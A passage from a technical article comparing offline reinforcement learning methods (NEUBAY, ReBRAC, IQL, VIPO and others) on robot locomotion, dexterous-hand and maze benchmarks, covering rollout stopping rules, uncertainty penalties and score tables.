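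The same experiment helps explain why halfcheetah suffered least when Sims and colleagues replaced the model with the simulator. The robot itself matters, apart from any difference in rollout length, since with ten steps for every robot NEUBAY averages 62.1 on halfcheetah, 5.1 on hopper and 7.2 on walker2d. One possible reason is that halfcheetah's episodes never end early. The other two robots can fall, and a critic that fails to account for a fall greatly overestimates the return.

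### What the stopping rule asks of disagreement

The disagreement threshold for stopping a rollout has to be high. A threshold at the 90th percentile would allow about ten steps on average if the models' predictions differed as much on imagined steps as on recorded ones. In practice, rollouts with this threshold lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps, and NEUBAY scored 5 or less on 16 datasets.

A stopping rule only has to detect the worst errors, while a penalty has to be roughly the right size at every step. Ni and colleagues found rank correlations between disagreement and error below 0.6 in 5 of their 18 tests. They argue that this matters less for their method because its threshold still separated the severe errors from the rest.

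Like the penalty, the stopping rule doesn't catch a wrong prediction if all 100 models agree on it, so the rollout continues. A policy might also exploit the rule in a way that a penalty discourages, by steering towards a state where the models disagree, ending the rollout there and collecting an inflated estimate from the critic. The long rollouts suggest that this did not usually happen.

### Scores, and what a penalty adds

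Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on 33 datasets:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit hand, without the relocate task | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY trails VIPO on D4RL locomotion only because of hopper-medium, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO 107.7. Over the other eleven datasets, NEUBAY averaged 82.5 and VIPO 81.4. On NeoRL, NEUBAY's shortfall comes mostly from walker2d, where it averaged 52.4 and VIPO 75.4. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on seven of the 33 datasets, although three of those leads were smaller than one point.

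A comparison between whole methods cannot isolate the penalty. Ni and colleagues therefore put one into NEUBAY and left everything else alone. They divided disagreement by its average over the dataset, so that λ is the penalty for a typical recorded step:

| λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit, 3 datasets | AntMaze, 4 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
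| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

No single penalty weight improves the average scores by more than a fraction of a point, and strong penalties lower scores substantially. The harm is clearest on random data such as walker2d-random, where the score fell from 34.1 to 0.0 at λ = 5. The bandit example would suggest this result, since staying near random behavior is worthless.

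The penalty produced large gains on two hopper datasets that are not apparent from the averages. A weight of 0.2 raised the score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8, and a weight of 0.04 raised it on hopper-random from 24.5 to 48.2. With the best of the five weights for each dataset, the twelve locomotion scores would average 86.8, above VIPO's 83.6. That figure is somewhat inflated, because picking the best of five noisy results tends to favor lucky ones, but nearly all of the improvement comes from these two datasets and is too large to be luck alone. The penalty can therefore improve NEUBAY substantially, but only if the user knows which datasets to apply it to.

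The comparison also slightly favors λ = 0. Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without a penalty, testing up to 15 combinations per locomotion dataset in the simulator, and did not retune them for each λ. The Adroit and AntMaze columns leave out the datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero, where a penalty could only have helped.

Even so, the collapse on AntMaze is remarkable for such a small weight. In this version of the task, the robot receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, reaching a goal 200 steps away is worth about 13 points more than never reaching it. A penalty of about 0.15 per step on the way would cancel that advantage if standing still carried no penalty. At λ = 0.04, the penalty is that large when disagreement is about four times the dataset's average, which is possible on unfamiliar stretches of a maze because disagreement varies so widely.

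Memory was essential in the mazes and mostly dispensable elsewhere. A policy that saw only the current state averaged 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, 66.8 on NeoRL and 1.3 on the four mazes. Ni and colleagues suggest that a robot uncertain about a maze's layout has to gather information over time, whereas a single observation often provides enough information about a walking robot. The locomotion scores are therefore weak evidence for the benefit of adapting to the real environment, which the bandit example illustrates, but much better evidence for the benefit of long rollouts.

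The size of the ensemble matters more than it did for MOPO. With 20 models instead of 100, the D4RL locomotion average fell to 71.6, and with 5 it fell to 65.9. A larger ensemble is practical to train, since 128 models took six hours on one graphics card, only five times as long as eight. Training the policy took another 4.4 hours.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

ReBRAC and IQL avoid the problem by keeping the policy near actions whose results are recorded in the data, and neither needs a dynamics model.

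ReBRAC, from Tarasov and colleagues, uses imitation twice. The policy tries to increase

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) - \beta_1\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, and the critic's target is

$$r + \gamma\Big(Q(s',\pi(s')) - \beta_2\lVert\pi(s')-a'\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $a'$ is the action recorded at the next state. This is still a penalty, but it grows with distance from the recorded action, not with disagreement. It works even where all the critics share an error. It also discourages a good unseen action as much as a bad one at the same distance.

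IQL, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2022), never asks the critic about an unseen action during training. It learns a value $V(s)$ for each state by minimizing

$$\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

over recorded actions only. With τ = 0.5 this gives the average value of those actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, τ = 0.9 gives $V = 9$. The critic then trains towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, and the policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than $V$.

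IQL subtracts no penalty, but it is still strongly pessimistic. Ni and colleagues prove that choosing only among recorded actions is equivalent to assuming that every unseen action earns the lowest possible reward forever. A method without a penalty term can therefore be more pessimistic than one with it.

This kind of pessimism lowers scores considerably on mediocre data. In the scores Wang and colleagues list, IQL averages 77.0 on the nine locomotion datasets without random data, and NEUBAY averages 96.2. (They print IQL's average as 83.3, which does not match its nine scores.) On halfcheetah-medium, IQL scores 47.4 and NEUBAY scores 78.6.

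The order reverses on the Adroit pen task, where mistakes are easy and demonstrations are good:

| Method | pen-human | pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the recorded behavior | 88.7 | 68.7 |
| Imitation | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| EDAC | 52.1 | 68.2 |
| MOBILE | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| NEUBAY | 20.8 | 91.3 |
| IQL | 78.5 | 83.4 |
| ReBRAC | 103.2 | 102.8 |

On the 25 human demonstrations, only ReBRAC did better than the recorded behavior. NEUBAY did worse than any other method in the table, and the best penalty raised its score only to 35.9. A hundred models trained on so little data are apparently too inaccurate, whether the policy averages over them or is penalized where they disagree. NEUBAY beat IQL on the cloned dataset, which is at least 50 times as large.

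### Which data favor which method

Ni and colleagues conclude that their method suits poor data and medium-quality data with moderate coverage, and is weaker on narrow data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of the first kind, 5 of 7 of the second and 3 of 15 of the third. Regrouping the locomotion scores by kind of data gives a direct comparison with VIPO:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY | VIPO |
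|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (D4RL random, NeoRL low) | 6 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Mixed (medium-replay, medium-expert) | 6 | 104.5 | 104.4 |
| Narrow (D4RL medium, NeoRL medium and high) | 9 | 77.1 | 87.1 |

The two methods perform equally well on mixed data, and the penalized one does better on narrow data, as expected. But it also does better on poor data, where NEUBAY beat it on only one of the six datasets, walker2d-random. The lesson from the bandit applies when the penalty is heavy, but not when the penalty is well tuned and the models are accurate.

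Even less caution can be enough when the data is broad. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary algorithms succeeded on tens of millions of Atari transitions, and an optimistic variant of MOPO that did well on halfcheetah-random but worse on other D4RL data.

For human or expert demonstrations, the pen results favor ReBRAC, or IQL if the user cannot test several policies. The maze results also favor ReBRAC over IQL and over NEUBAY, which scored almost zero in the large mazes. NEUBAY's low scores may be partly due to a setting unrelated to pessimism, γ = 0.99, which also hurt ReBRAC badly in the mazes. The maze scores of NEUBAY and ReBRAC are also not strictly comparable, because NEUBAY's rollouts use a hand-coded rule that reveals when the robot has reached the goal.

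Wang and colleagues varied how strongly DOSER penalizes unfamiliar actions on the halfcheetah datasets. Narrow data needed a strong penalty to prevent overestimation, while more diverse data did better with a weak one. When they removed DOSER's distinction between good and bad unfamiliar actions and penalized them all, its average score over nine locomotion datasets fell only from 93.2 to 91.6, so suppressing good unfamiliar actions did little harm on these tasks.

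Penalties remained the standard approach in the second half of 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), a book-length introduction, presents the reward minus λ times uncertainty as the generic form of model-based offline learning. It describes MOPO's uncertainty estimate as ensemble disagreement, which MOPO's default penalty does not measure.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that penalties need careful tuning and may restrict exploration when a policy continues to learn online. Its method, HiP3, postpones the choice of λ by using MOPO's uncertainty estimate to train a set of policies that range from cautious to optimistic, then choosing among them according to the current state during online fine-tuning. Someone who must deploy a single policy without online experience cannot postpone the choice this way.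 For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting the penalty back.
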